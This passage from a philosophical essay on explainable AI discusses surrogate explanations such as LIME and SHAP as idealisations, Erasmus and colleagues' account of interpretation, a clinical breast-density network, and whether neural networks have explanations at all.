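Sullivan agrees that an approximation is not faulty just because it is false, and asks what else could make it faulty. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The limit was a deliberate simplification to save computation, like those in the gas law, but it made the model attribute too much of the pollution to farms. RIVM later removed it.

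Sullivan's framework covers what purpose an idealisation serves, what scientific practice it belongs to, whether it passes tests that express the values of that practice, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. These four parts must also fit together. LIME has difficulties with each part.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model. But Sullivan points out that trust does not always require understanding, since patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand. An explanation could therefore raise trust without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Let us suppose the explanation's purpose is to help people understand why the program gave "not bad" a score of 2.

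Sullivan uses minimalist idealisation, a theory by the philosopher Michael Strevens, as a working hypothesis about the practice, because researchers have not settled what kind of idealisation their methods are supposed to produce. The theory allows a model to leave out or distort only what makes no difference to the result.

Sullivan then turns the theory into rules that an experiment could check. Let b be the black box and e the explanation model. The map rule requires

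b(x) = e(x) for every input x.

The elimination rule requires

b(X − Y) = b(X),

where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of features that the explanation rates as irrelevant. A weaker version of either rule asks only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

In the film-review example, LIME breaks the map rule on all four texts. It also breaks the elimination rule, because removing the supposedly irrelevant word "bad" turns a favourable score into an unfavourable one. For real models, Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often did worse. Sullivan doubts that even 80% agreement shows that a method has found what makes the difference.

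Sullivan knew of no experiment that captures the elimination rule, but Han and colleagues' test on life expectancy comes close. In that test, the ranking of methods changed depending on how the researchers altered the supposedly unimportant features. Whether an explanation passes therefore depends on what counts as removing a feature, which the rule does not specify.

The last condition concerns the audience. Physicists know where the gas law is false, but most people who receive an explanation of a loan decision don't know where that explanation is false. A company could also generate several explanations and show customers the most agreeable one, which would deceive them even if it were a technically sound idealisation.

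An explanation's purpose can change which distortions are acceptable. If a bank refused an applicant mainly because of age, and the applicant asks what to do next, advice about debts that omits age may be more helpful. The same advice would be deceptive if given as the reason for the refusal.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as minimalist idealisations but suggests that they might do better as part of a set. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Using several methods also makes cheating harder. In one experiment, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP. But somebody would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and Sullivan warns that several at once may confuse people.

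### Toy models whose target is a model

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez doubts that surrogates are idealisations of the usual kinds. Páez compares the simplest surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, with the toy models used in science. In one toy model, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people on a grid move when too few of their neighbours are like them. Mild preferences for similar neighbours produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model can teach people something about segregation without approximating a real city.

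A toy model in science, like a full scientific model, has a target in the world, whereas a surrogate's target is another model. Páez argues that this difference rules out two familiar accounts of idealisation.

Scientists use Galilean idealisations to simplify a problem until better mathematics or faster computers let them restore the missing detail. With a neural network, the detailed calculation already exists, but people cannot follow it. A surrogate with all the detail restored would be the network it was meant to explain.

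Aristotelian idealisations keep only the true causes that make a difference, as in Strevens's theory. Páez thinks surrogates cannot meet this standard either, because a cause either makes a difference or doesn't, while many surrogates fit equally well using different features and weights.

That objection goes too far. Páez supports it with a quotation about interpretable models that researchers fit to data, and many such models can be equally good. But a trained network is a fixed function, so deleting "bad" either changes its score or doesn't. Because many surrogates can fit the network well, a good fit is not enough to identify what makes the difference to its score, but that doesn't mean there is nothing to identify.

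On Páez's own account, a small tree represents a complicated model because somebody uses it that way for some purpose, and it is valuable if it helps that person use the complicated model successfully. Páez's example is a tree that researchers extracted from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest sorted patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. A developer could use the tree to look for faults in the forest, and a patient could see from it that lower cholesterol together with less smoking might change the forest's classification. Páez grants that surrogates like this tree do not contain the causal information needed to tell whether these changes would prevent diabetes.

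A surrogate that doesn't have to resemble the original model may still have to approximate it. Páez requires a toy surrogate to come reasonably close to the original's performance, which nobody asks of Schelling's grid, and to pass tests with users. Requiring user tests would exclude a lot of current work. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of the 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included user studies.

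"Performance" here could mean success at the task or agreement with the model. In another of Páez's examples, researchers used a dataset of 165,000 cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and it did as well as random forests with 64 features. But the researchers fitted it to data about defendants, not to the forests' outputs. Two models that are each correct in 90% of yes-or-no cases can disagree in as many as 20%. A judge who learns the checklist therefore has a good rule for making decisions but may still mispredict what a forest would decide.

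### Stating the limits

Oh proposes a principle called bounded factivity, under which an explanation has to be true only within limits and simplifications that people openly acknowledge. For example, the three-branch rule gives an output of 3 for every input below −2, which is false of the network, but the rule is within 1 of the network's output for inputs from −4 to 4. Stating that range and error turns the false approximation into a true but vaguer statement about the network. For an input of −2.9, it implies only that the output lies between 2 and 4, not that it is exactly 3.

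Oh also replies to Rudin that interpretable models are simplifications too, so anyone who accepts a simple model of the world despite its errors should accept a simple model of a network on the same terms. But this misses part of Rudin's concern. If a court uses a three-rule list, people can read the rules that produce the prediction, however badly those rules describe criminals. If the court instead uses a network and explains it with a surrogate, people read the surrogate's rules while the network produces the prediction.

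Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which researchers trained models on images of pancreatic tissue and used post hoc methods to see what the models relied on. The results led them to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with the disease. They measured the distances, adjusted for age, sex and body mass, and found that the fat cells were closer. The explanation was useful without being exact, but the evidence for the biological claim came from the measurements.

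Oh and Jin (2026) generalize this point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, arguing that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not show how the phenomenon itself works. In the earlier thermostat example, someone could describe the hidden units of both networks without error and still be unable to tell from those descriptions which network, if either, resembles the heating system. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that scientists support them with other evidence.

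Oh concedes that bounded factivity does not yet come with measurable criteria for what counts as a sufficient bound. This is where the comparison with physics is weakest. Physicists can derive a more exact version of the gas law,

PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

where V on the right-hand side is the volume per mole and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. For the carbon dioxide above, the first correction, B/V, is about −0.4% at 25 litres and −21% at half a litre. Anyone who uses the simple law can therefore work out beforehand where it will fail. LIME gives distant inputs less and less weight but has no boundary at which its claim stops, so what it produces is a list of weights with no region attached.

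A local surrogate also has no track record. Scientists have used the gas law on many gases since 1834, whereas LIME fits a new linear model for every prediction. Sullivan notes that idealisations in science usually move from particular cases towards general patterns, while methods like LIME distort the general pattern to describe a single case. Unlike a gas, a model can also be designed to produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sullivan cites, built classifiers that hid their most important feature from LIME and SHAP.

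Surrogates are easier to test than the gas law, because anyone with access to the original model can check them against it with little effort. Their limits are missing mostly because researchers haven't done this work and published the results. The limits should cover kinds of question as well as ranges of input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a model, and measures its errors on those questions. If the set includes "What would the program predict if this person moved south?", the north rule fails.

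Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose a stricter standard for surrogates. They borrow from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit everything observable but need not be true about what nobody can observe. A surrogate must match the black box on every recorded input. Its developers have to revise it whenever a new record contradicts it, and document how they built and changed it. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate describes the black box's real reasoning.

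This gives the surrogate a definite but narrow domain. If the only recorded inputs to the small network are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the three-branch rule passes. It fails once someone records 2.5, for which the network gives 2.5 and the rule gives 3. The gas law could not pass, since it is slightly off even at 25 litres. Müller and colleagues thus forbid even small, well-understood errors like the gas law's, which leave it useful, while allowing errors of any size on inputs that nobody has tried.

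## Interpretation as a relation between two explanations

The writers discussed in the previous section judge a surrogate by comparing it with the model it stands in for. Erasmus and colleagues instead compare the explanation that a network already has (the interpretandum) with a more understandable one (the interpretans). In their view, people who ask for "explainable AI" need help understanding an explanation that already exists.

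### The parts of an interpretation

An explanation has three parts: the thing to be explained (the explanandum), what explains it (the explanans) and a process that connects them. The process depends on the kind of explanation. In a *deductive-nomological* explanation, which the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described in 1948, the process is a deduction from true premises, and at least one of the premises it needs must be a law or something like one. For example, a steel ball rolls across a flat table because magnets attract all ferrous metals and someone has put a magnet nearby. Other kinds of explanation use statistical inference, trace causes or describe a mechanism.

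A deductive explanation of the small network's output of 3 derives it from the law-like premise that the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the observation that x was −3.

This whole explanation can serve as an interpretandum. The interpretans is another whole explanation, such as "the network drops the minus sign from negative numbers; the input was −3; so the output was 3". An interpretation also needs a *process of interpretation*, which shows how the two are related. Here, this means pointing out that for any negative x the first hidden unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so the output must be −x. Without this step, nobody would have reason to think the simple explanation had anything to do with the network. A loan applicant who receives a short list of reasons for a refusal is in that position, because the list is at most an interpretans.

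An interpretation succeeds if its user finds the new explanation (the interpretans) easier to understand than the original (the interpretandum). A network is interpretable if someone can interpret an explanation that involves it. An explanation that people already understand is trivially interpretable, since it can be its own interpretans.

Beisbart and Räz find this use of the words "rather stipulative". They object that interpretability researchers want to understand a model and its behaviour, not an explanation they already have. Whether there is an explanation to start from is a real dispute, but the complaint about usage is weaker because usage varies so much. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review of medical research, describes a proposal that ties "explainability" to a model's internal logic. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and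 Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties "interpretability" to the inner workings instead. It reserves "explainability" for connecting a model to existing scientific knowledge, which requires interpreting the model first.

Erasmus and colleagues use the opposite order, in which explanation comes first. The difference is partly one of terminology, though, because they count connecting a model's variables to scientific knowledge as a form of interpretation.

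### Partial and total interpretation

A *partial* interpretation explains the same thing in a different way. "It drops the minus sign" is a partial interpretation of the calculation with the weights, because both explain why the output was 3. Erasmus and colleagues think people usually want this at first, since someone who cannot follow an explanation of an output still wants to know about that output.

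A partial interpretation can also keep both the explanans and the explanandum and replace only the process between them. In the small network, someone could skip the first hidden unit because a negative input always leaves it at zero, which makes the deduction slightly shorter. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The proof relies on a computer for steps that no person could hold in mind. A shorter proof from the same axioms would be an interpretation of it.

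In a *total* interpretation, the explanans, the explanandum and the deduction all change. If we replace x with its meaning in the thermostat example, the explanans becomes "the forecast equals the number of degrees between the room and its setting, and the room is three degrees too cold", and the explanandum becomes "the network forecast three units of power". The deduction keeps the same steps but is now about degrees and power, which is enough to count as a change.

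Erasmus and colleagues describe a similar substitution in medicine. An explanation drawn from a network might be that a variable v is relevant to classifying breast tissue, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what v is. If investigating the system shows that v stands for radiologically white tissue (tissue that looks white on an X-ray), we can replace v with "radiologically white tissue" throughout the explanation.

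In total interpretation, the old explanation is about one thing and the new explanation is about another, so we need a reason why understanding the new one should help anybody with the old one. Partial interpretation avoids this difficulty. The reason is easy to find in the thermostat example. Whoever built the network decided that x would stand for degrees and the output for units of power, so a forecast of three units is an output of 3.

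Often the connection is looser. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that people might interpret an explanation about whiteness on an X-ray using one about tissue density, if they can justify the substitution. It is partly justified because the glandular and fibrous tissue in dense breasts appears on mammograms as thick white lines and solid white patches, as MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer* describes. But a metal clip left by an earlier biopsy also looks white, and an explanation that replaced "white" with "dense" would be wrong about the clip. Erasmus and colleagues add that a close similarity between two phenomena is a good place to start looking, but doesn't guarantee that understanding one will help with the other.

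### Local and global interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues use "local" to compare what two explanations explain, whereas many computer scientists use it to describe a method. Let D be everything explanation E explains, and D′ everything E′ explains. E′ is local relative to E if and only if D′ is a subset of D.

They illustrate this with gravity. Newton's law, together with the masses and positions of the eight planets, explains the forces between all 28 pairs of planets. If we care only about Earth, we can replace the general law with a narrower one about the force between Earth and any other body, which explains seven of the 28 forces. The explanation with the narrower law is local relative to the one with Newton's law.

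Their other example is a network that has learned the absolute value. The law h(x) = |x| explains its outputs for the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3. Restricted to x > 0, the law becomes f(x) = x, which explains the outputs for 1 and 3. D contains four facts of the form "the input −3 gave 3", and D′ contains two of them. The facts have to include the inputs because otherwise D and D′ would both be the set {1, 3}, even though E′ covers half as many cases.

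Every set is a subset of itself, so by this definition every explanation is local relative to itself. The summary in Beisbart and Räz avoids this by requiring the local explanation to cover only part of what the original covers.

An explanation can be local relative to one explanation but not another. "For positive inputs, the output is x" is local relative to an explanation of all the network's outputs, but it covers more than an explanation of the output for the input 3. Localising also doesn't always make an explanation simpler. If we restrict the network to inputs between −1 and 1, the shortest exact law is still |x|. The law becomes simpler only if the restricted range doesn't cross zero.

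Erasmus and colleagues place both LIME and SHAP in this category because they take each method to define a distance between inputs and then approximate the model near one input. That description fits LIME better than SHAP. SHAP's regression gives a text that keeps only one word of a review the same weight as a text that drops only one word, although the second is much closer to the original.

### Approximative and isomorphic interpretation

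When an explanation includes a network f that is too complicated to follow, an *approximative* interpretation replaces f with a simpler function g that has similar outputs. "Similar" requires a choice of what to compare. Erasmus and colleagues point out that mice may resemble humans in how they respond to a drug but not in eloquence. For networks, they suggest a measure such as the squared deviation,

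∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx.

For the three-branch rule and the small network, the squared error integrates to 8/3 over the inputs from −4 to 4, an average of 1/3. Whether the rule is a good interpretans also depends on whether its user finds it easier to understand than the network.

Approximating an explanation often changes what it explains. For the input −2.9, the three-branch rule implies that the output was 3, but the network's output was 2.9. This is a reason to treat approximation as a form of total interpretation, as Erasmus and colleagues do, whether or not something slightly false can count as an explanation.

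An *isomorphic* interpretation loses no accuracy. The small network has one with two branches:

- If x is negative, flip its sign.
- Otherwise, leave x as it is.

This rule gives the right output for every input. Its branches also match the network's parts, because the first hidden unit produces the output when x is positive and the second produces it when x is negative. Someone who learns the rule can therefore also learn what each hidden unit does.

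In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves the relations between their parts. Erasmus and colleagues seem to use the word more broadly. They write that when a tree approximates a network to an arbitrary degree of accuracy, we have "in a way, gone beyond approximation into interpretation by isomorphism". On this usage, a tree only has to match the network's outputs to count as isomorphic to it.

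The difference matters for the alternative thermostat network, whose hidden units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 10). For inputs of −10 or more, the two-branch rule matches this network's outputs exactly, but the rule's branches do not match the hidden units. The rule is therefore an isomorphic interpretation of this network only in the broader sense.

How much an interpretans covers and how exact it is can vary independently, as four interpretations of the small network show.

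| Interpretans | Inputs it covers | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| If x is negative, flip its sign; otherwise, leave it | All | 0 |
| The output is x | Above 0 | 0 |
| The three-branch rule | −4 to 4 | 1 |
| The output is 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 |

Most methods that explain a single prediction belong with the last of these. Erasmus and colleagues include heatmaps here, which colour each part of an image by how much it influenced the output.

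### A network that rates breast density

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital built the breast-density network that Erasmus and colleagues use as their main example. It sorts mammograms into four standard categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Density matters partly because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram.

The researchers randomly selected 58,894 mammograms of 39,272 women, taken between January 2009 and May 2011. They trained the network on 41,479 of these, using radiologists' original ratings, and tested it on 8,677 others, according to *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*. The network agreed with the original radiologist on 77% of the test mammograms across the four density categories, and on 87% when judging only whether the tissue was dense. The hospital then put the network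 into routine use. Between January and May 2018, agreement was 90% across the four categories and 94% on whether the tissue was dense. Radiologists accepted 10,149 of 10,763 ratings on that second measure, according to RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*.

Erasmus and colleagues propose a statistical explanation of the network's high agreement with experts, based on its training method and data. This cannot be the whole explanation for the clinical figures. According to MIT News, radiologists in the clinic saw the network's rating when they opened a scan and then accepted or rejected it, so the rating may have influenced them.

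In a separate experiment, five radiologists rated 500 mammograms without seeing the network's ratings. The network's agreement with their consensus was 0.78 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 in the clinic and 0.67 in the original test. The original test may therefore have understated how well the network could match experts, perhaps because a consensus is more consistent than one person's opinion. Agreement in the clinic may be higher partly because the network's ratings influenced the radiologists there.

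Later evidence suggests that such systems change what radiologists record. In *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (2022), Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues studied 85,124 mammograms from three sites in 2017 and 2019. At the two sites that introduced a deep learning model in 2018, the adjusted odds of a "dense" rating fell by 7% and 19%. At the third site, which did not use the model, the odds rose by 13%.

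To explain a single rating, we need to know roughly how the network works. It is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional, which means that they slide small grids of weights across the image and add up the weighted values. The last layer combines the results into a probability for each category. Suppose that for one mammogram the probabilities are 0.60 for dense, 0.28 for heterogeneous, 0.10 for scattered and 0.02 for fatty. A full deductive explanation of the label would then run as follows:

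1. A network with this architecture and these weights (followed by a list of every weight) turns any image into four probabilities by this calculation (followed by every step).
2. The network gives each image the label with the highest probability.
3. This mammogram has these pixel values (followed by a list of every pixel).
4. Therefore, the probability of "dense" is 0.60, which is the highest, and the network labels the mammogram "dense".

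The first two statements serve as laws, and the third is an observation. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value in the explanans, but the deduction doesn't need it, and including it would make the explanation circular.

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so reading the list in the first statement at one weight a second would take more than four months. Even after reading it, nobody could tell why the model classified this mammogram as "dense" and another as not dense.

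Suppose that a radiologist wants to know which parts of the image mattered, and that LIME, working with patches of the mammogram instead of words, finds that

probability of "dense" ≈ 0.10 + 0.36a + 0.12b,

where a is 1 if patch A is visible and 0 if it is grey, and b does the same for patch B. For the complete mammogram, the formula gives 0.58, close to the network's 0.60. If someone greys out patch A, it gives 0.22. The most probable of four labels must have a probability of at least 0.25, so the formula implies that without patch A the network would not label the mammogram "dense". The radiologist can check this by greying out the patch and running the network again.

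The formula is an approximative interpretation. It is local relative to an explanation of how the network rates all mammograms, but not in any useful sense relative to the four-step deduction, which already concerns just this one mammogram. Whether it is a partial interpretation of that deduction depends on whether we wanted to explain the label or the probability. The formula explains the same label, since 0.58 is also high enough to make "dense" the most probable one, but a slightly different probability.

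Replacing "patch A" with "the white tissue in patch A", as in the example with v, would require more evidence. Greying out the patch removes its texture and edges along with its whiteness, so the experiment shows only that something in the patch mattered. To show that the whiteness mattered, the researchers would have to change only the brightness.

### How people lose understanding

Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complex, though the added complexity can easily keep people from understanding it. They base this on two claims that they find in most recent philosophical accounts of understanding. The first is that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it. The second is that having an explanation isn't enough, because understanding also depends on the person.

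The philosopher Henk de Regt, for example, requires that scientists be able to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who knows the two-branch rule can do this for the small network, because they can see that the output will never be negative and that larger inputs in either direction give larger outputs. No radiologist could do this with a list of 11 million weights, although an engineer who has worked on similar networks for years might manage a little.

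Because understanding depends on the person, someone can understand one explanation without understanding an equivalent one. Erasmus and colleagues describe understanding as "not isomorphism invariant". For example, someone who understands an English sentence may not understand its exact Japanese translation. Similarly, |x| equals √(x²) for every x, but a child who understands |x| as the distance from zero may never have heard of square roots.

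Isomorphic interpretation is useful because one of two equivalent explanations can be easier to understand than the other. Which one is easier can differ between people, so one person's interpretans can be another's interpretandum.

Erasmus and colleagues suspect that researchers often distil networks into decision trees because trees are familiar from everyday life. Trees and networks are both *universal approximators*, meaning they can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, at least over a limited range of inputs. Researchers can therefore make a tree match the network as closely as they want if they have the network label enough examples and let the tree grow large enough.

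But the growth can undo the benefit. The tree with a constant output on each branch needs 39 branches to stay within 0.1 of the small network, 399 to stay within 0.01 and 3,999 to stay within 0.001. Making the tree more accurate brings back complexity that it was supposed to remove. As Erasmus and colleagues argue, greater accuracy removes the understanding that came from approximating, and leaves only whatever advantage a tree has over a network as a kind of model. That advantage is small for a tree with 3,999 branches.

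The two-branch rule is also a tree, and it is exact. It is small because its branches end in the formulas x and −x rather than in constants. The size of a tree therefore depends partly on what its builders allow at the ends of its branches. For a network that reads mammograms, nobody knows which short formulas would work, if any.

Erasmus and colleagues note that there is little evidence that trees and linear models are easier to understand than networks, although some user studies have found that people do well with short rule lists and sparse linear models. They suggest also considering other kinds of model, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new case according to the most similar cases on record. Radiologists who are used to comparing scans might find this more natural than a tree.

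In *Interpretability and Unification*, a later reply to a critic, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) argue that approximating networks with trees has a benefit even when a particular tree is hard to read. Researchers can use the same technique on many different networks, so it connects explanations that would otherwise have little in common and gives the field what they call "at least a modicum of unification".

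### What counts as success

Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that their account lacks a theory of what makes an explanation understandable, and they leave that question to the social sciences. They accept that nobody can assess whether an interpretation has succeeded until someone decides which features of explanations provide understanding.

This is a large gap, since success was the point of interpreting anything. For the small network, "the output is |x|", "the output is √(x²)" and the two-branch rule are all global and exact. The three pairs of types give no reason to prefer one over the others.

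Erasmus and colleagues reject the assumption that only simple or linear models are understandable. They think it comes from trying to satisfy doctors, patients and the general public with a single explanation. With such a mixed audience, simplicity may be the only standard available, and insisting on it could lead hospitals to use weaker models. They would rather keep the complex model and give different users different interpretations. A claim that a network is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which users can understand it.

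In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) tries to explain what makes the standard examples of understandable models understandable. Räz judges how well people grasp a model by what they can do, such as picture it, roughly predict its behavior, or work out how changing the input would change the output, and not by whether they feel they understand it.

Linear models are easy to interpret because each weight shows how strongly one input counts, the contributions add up, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. The formula for the mammogram has all these properties, so a radiologist can see at once that patch A counts three times as much as patch B. Decision trees are understandable in a different way, because they divide the inputs into regions and give a simple answer for each. Räz concludes that the two kinds of model differ too much to share one standard of interpretability.

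Both kinds also become harder to grasp as the number of inputs increases. A linear model with two inputs is a flat surface, which is easy to picture, but nobody can picture one with a thousand inputs. If the formula for the mammogram had a separate term for each of several hundred patches, it would still be linear, but it might not help the radiologist. Räz argues elsewhere that simplicity has no formal characterisation, which makes it unlikely that a single formula could measure how understandable an interpretation is.

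Another possible standard is compression. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging explanations of networks by a set of virtues, and links good explanations to the ability to compress observations by exploiting their regularities. By this standard, the two-branch rule is far better than the tree with 3,999 branches, which seems right. But √(x²) is even shorter, and it doesn't help the child who hasn't learned square roots.

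Since an interpretation's success depends on the user, it has to be tested on users. A hospital could give one group of radiologists the four-step deduction and another the formula with patches A and B, then ask both to predict what the network would do if patch A were grey. If the group with the formula did better, the interpretation would have succeeded for those radiologists and that kind of question.

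## Whether neural networks have explanations to interpret

In the test just described, some radiologists receive the four-step deduction, with every weight and pixel written out. If that deduction isn't an explanation, the simpler formula about patches A and B can't be an interpretation of one, and the interpretation view loses its starting premise. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the deduction is an explanation, using a general claim about complexity and four accounts of explanation that philosophers of science had developed for other purposes.

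### The indefeasibility thesis

They are responding to an odd argument about medical AI. Accurate systems must be complex, complex systems are hard to explain, and people cannot judge whether to trust a system that nobody can explain. So the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether to trust it, although accuracy ought to count in its favour.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complex systems are no harder to explain than simple ones. Their *indefeasibility thesis* is that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. The explanation is still an explanation even if the extra detail makes it worse or too long for anyone to follow.

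Someone explaining why the steel ball rolls towards a magnet could add the distance to the magnet, the friction of the table and a set of deeper laws that together entail that magnets attract ferrous metals. The ball's movement would still follow from true premises. If we explain that some salt dissolved because all salt dissolves in water, pointlessly adding that a witch hexed the salt makes the explanation worse, but the deduction still works. Changing the law to "only hexed salt dissolves" would ruin the explanation, but only because the new law is false.

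The same reasoning applies to networks. We can deduce the small network's output of 3 from its weights and its input. If we add another hidden unit, the deduction gets a little longer. We could keep adding units until the network had 11 million weights, and we could still deduce its output in the same way.

This shows only that complexity is a bad reason to deny that a network has an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues still need the four accounts to show that the deduction for the smallest network is an explanation.

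### Four accounts applied to a network

| Account | What explaining something requires | Application to the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deducing it from true premises, including a law | Deduce the label from the weights, the pixels and the rule that the most probable category wins |
| Inductive-statistical | Showing that a statistical law and particular facts make it probable | Infer the network's high agreement with radiologists from its training method and data |
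| Causal-mechanical | Tracing the causal processes behind it and the points where they interact | Follow the image through the operations of each layer and the signals between units |
| New mechanist | Identifying the parts and activities that regularly produce it, without gaps | Describe how units and layers turn the image into a label |

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the causal-mechanical account of explanation in 1984. He defined a causal process as one that can carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. In noise-cancelling headphones, the processes are two sound waves, which interact when they meet and cancel each other.

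New mechanists take biology as their model. Their explanation of how a cell makes a protein lists parts, such as ribosomes and messenger RNA, and activities, such as binding, from the start of the process to the release of the protein. In the small network, the parts are the three units, and the activities are multiplying, applying ReLU and adding. We could also describe the circuits that carry out the arithmetic, but Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the units unless there were some sign that a classification depended on the hardware.

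The inductive-statistical account fits networks worst. Hempel devised it for single events and required the premises to make the event highly probable. As Páez points out, Erasmus and colleagues instead use it to explain the network's rate of agreement with experts, and they never say how details of the training become a statistical law. One might find such a law by training many networks in the same way and recording how often each agrees with radiologists, but not by studying a single network. The account adds very little to our understanding of single predictions. If we already know that a cat detector is reliable, we learn nothing new from being told that it will probably recognise the next cat.

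The indefeasibility thesis is also doubtful here. Suppose that a network agrees with radiologists on 90% of all mammograms but on only 30% of those that show an implant. If we knew only that a scan was a mammogram, we would expect the network and the radiologists to agree, but if we also knew that it showed an implant, we would expect them to disagree. If they do agree on that scan, the fuller set of premises makes their agreement improbable and so, by Hempel's standard, no longer explains it. Erasmus and colleagues would call this a less successful explanation rather than no explanation. But they also write that a gene mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if the probability of cancer given the mutation were lower, which suggests that probability affects whether something is an explanation as well as how good it is.

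A deduction doesn't have this weakness, because adding true premises can't make it invalid. The new mechanist account has a different weakness. Some philosophers hold that certain systems resist mechanistic explanation because their parts interact too heavily for anyone to separate what each contributes. Erasmus and colleagues reply that networks are not such systems, since we can describe them as units that pass signals to one another. But this description shows only that a network has parts. In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein (2026) argues that there is empirical evidence against the claim that networks can be decomposed, and that central examples of research on their internal parts do not yield mechanistic explanations.

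Each hidden unit in the small network has a clear function, but a list of 11 million weights doesn't identify what any part does. If Stein is right, the list may not count as a mechanistic explanation of the label "dense", even though one could still deduce the label from it.

### Explaining much with little

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that the thesis holds for all four accounts but objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out a fifth, the *unificationist* account, under which the thesis fails. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this account in the 1980s. According to this account, science explains by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument.

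An argument pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. Newton's mechanics has blanks for masses, positions, velocities and forces. Filling these in different ways gives the orbits of the planets, the path of a cannonball or the rise of the tides. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns and puts stricter limits on what can go in the blanks. Without the last condition, a pattern such as "P; if P, then Q; therefore Q" would unify almost everything.

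Prasetya argues that the mammogram network does badly on two of these counts. It yields conclusions only about images of breast tissue, and it needs a huge number of premises to derive them, because each weight is a premise. Prasetya reasonably dismisses joining all the weights into one very long premise as a trick. Complexity therefore does make the network less explainable on Kitcher's account, and the network has no unifying explanation.

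Erasmus and Brunet reply that a long description of one network can still be an explanation, even if it unifies very little. They hold that a derivation from a less unified set still explains its conclusion, though it adds less to our understanding.

That is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's view that a derivation is an explanation only if it belongs to the set that best unifies our beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the reason for this restriction with a flagpole. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher argues that we already derive the sizes of things from how they came into being and what happened to them afterwards. If we also derived sizes from shadows, we would have one more pattern but no new conclusions. If we derived them only from shadows, we would lose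 conclusions, because many objects cast no shadow. The best set therefore excludes the shadow derivation. If derivations from sets that unify our beliefs less well also counted, the shadow would explain the flagpole's height.

Prasetya is therefore right about Kitcher, but the claim that the network fails Kitcher's test is less convincing. Kitcher counts patterns, not premises. In the small network, the pattern "the unit multiplies its input by w and applies ReLU" covers both hidden units, with w = 1 for one and w = −1 for the other. Larger networks repeat a few such patterns millions of times with different numbers. The weights fill in the blanks, much as the masses of the planets do in Newton's mechanics. The units perform the same kind of calculation, so this is not the trick of joining premises together.

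Prasetya also allows that the verdict might change if the weights could be derived from a smaller set of principles. Training comes close to providing such a set, because one can derive the final weights from the starting weights, the training examples and the rule for adjusting the weights, given a record of the random choices made during training. The examples may include tens of thousands of images, but they are particular facts, not new patterns.

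In the stronger part of their reply, Erasmus and Brunet argue that unification belongs to theories, so we should look for it in the science of networks, not in the explanation of one output. The standard training method, gradient descent, works for many different networks, and the ResNet-18 design behind the mammogram network can also sort photographs into the roughly 1,000 categories of a well-known image collection. Kitcher gave no exact rule for weighing the number of patterns against their strictness and reach, so nobody can calculate whether the science of networks is unified enough. But Prasetya's argument that it isn't depends on counting each weight as a separate kind of premise.

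Kitcher's account is disputed. Shaffer's *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* challenges the idea that explanation essentially involves unification. Prasetya acknowledges that Kitcher's account and the other four accounts all have critics, and proposes asking in what sense AI systems are explainable instead of whether they are. Erasmus and Brunet agree. This approach is compatible with their theory of interpretation, which needs only one sense in which there is an explanation to start from.

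### Whether weights can serve as laws

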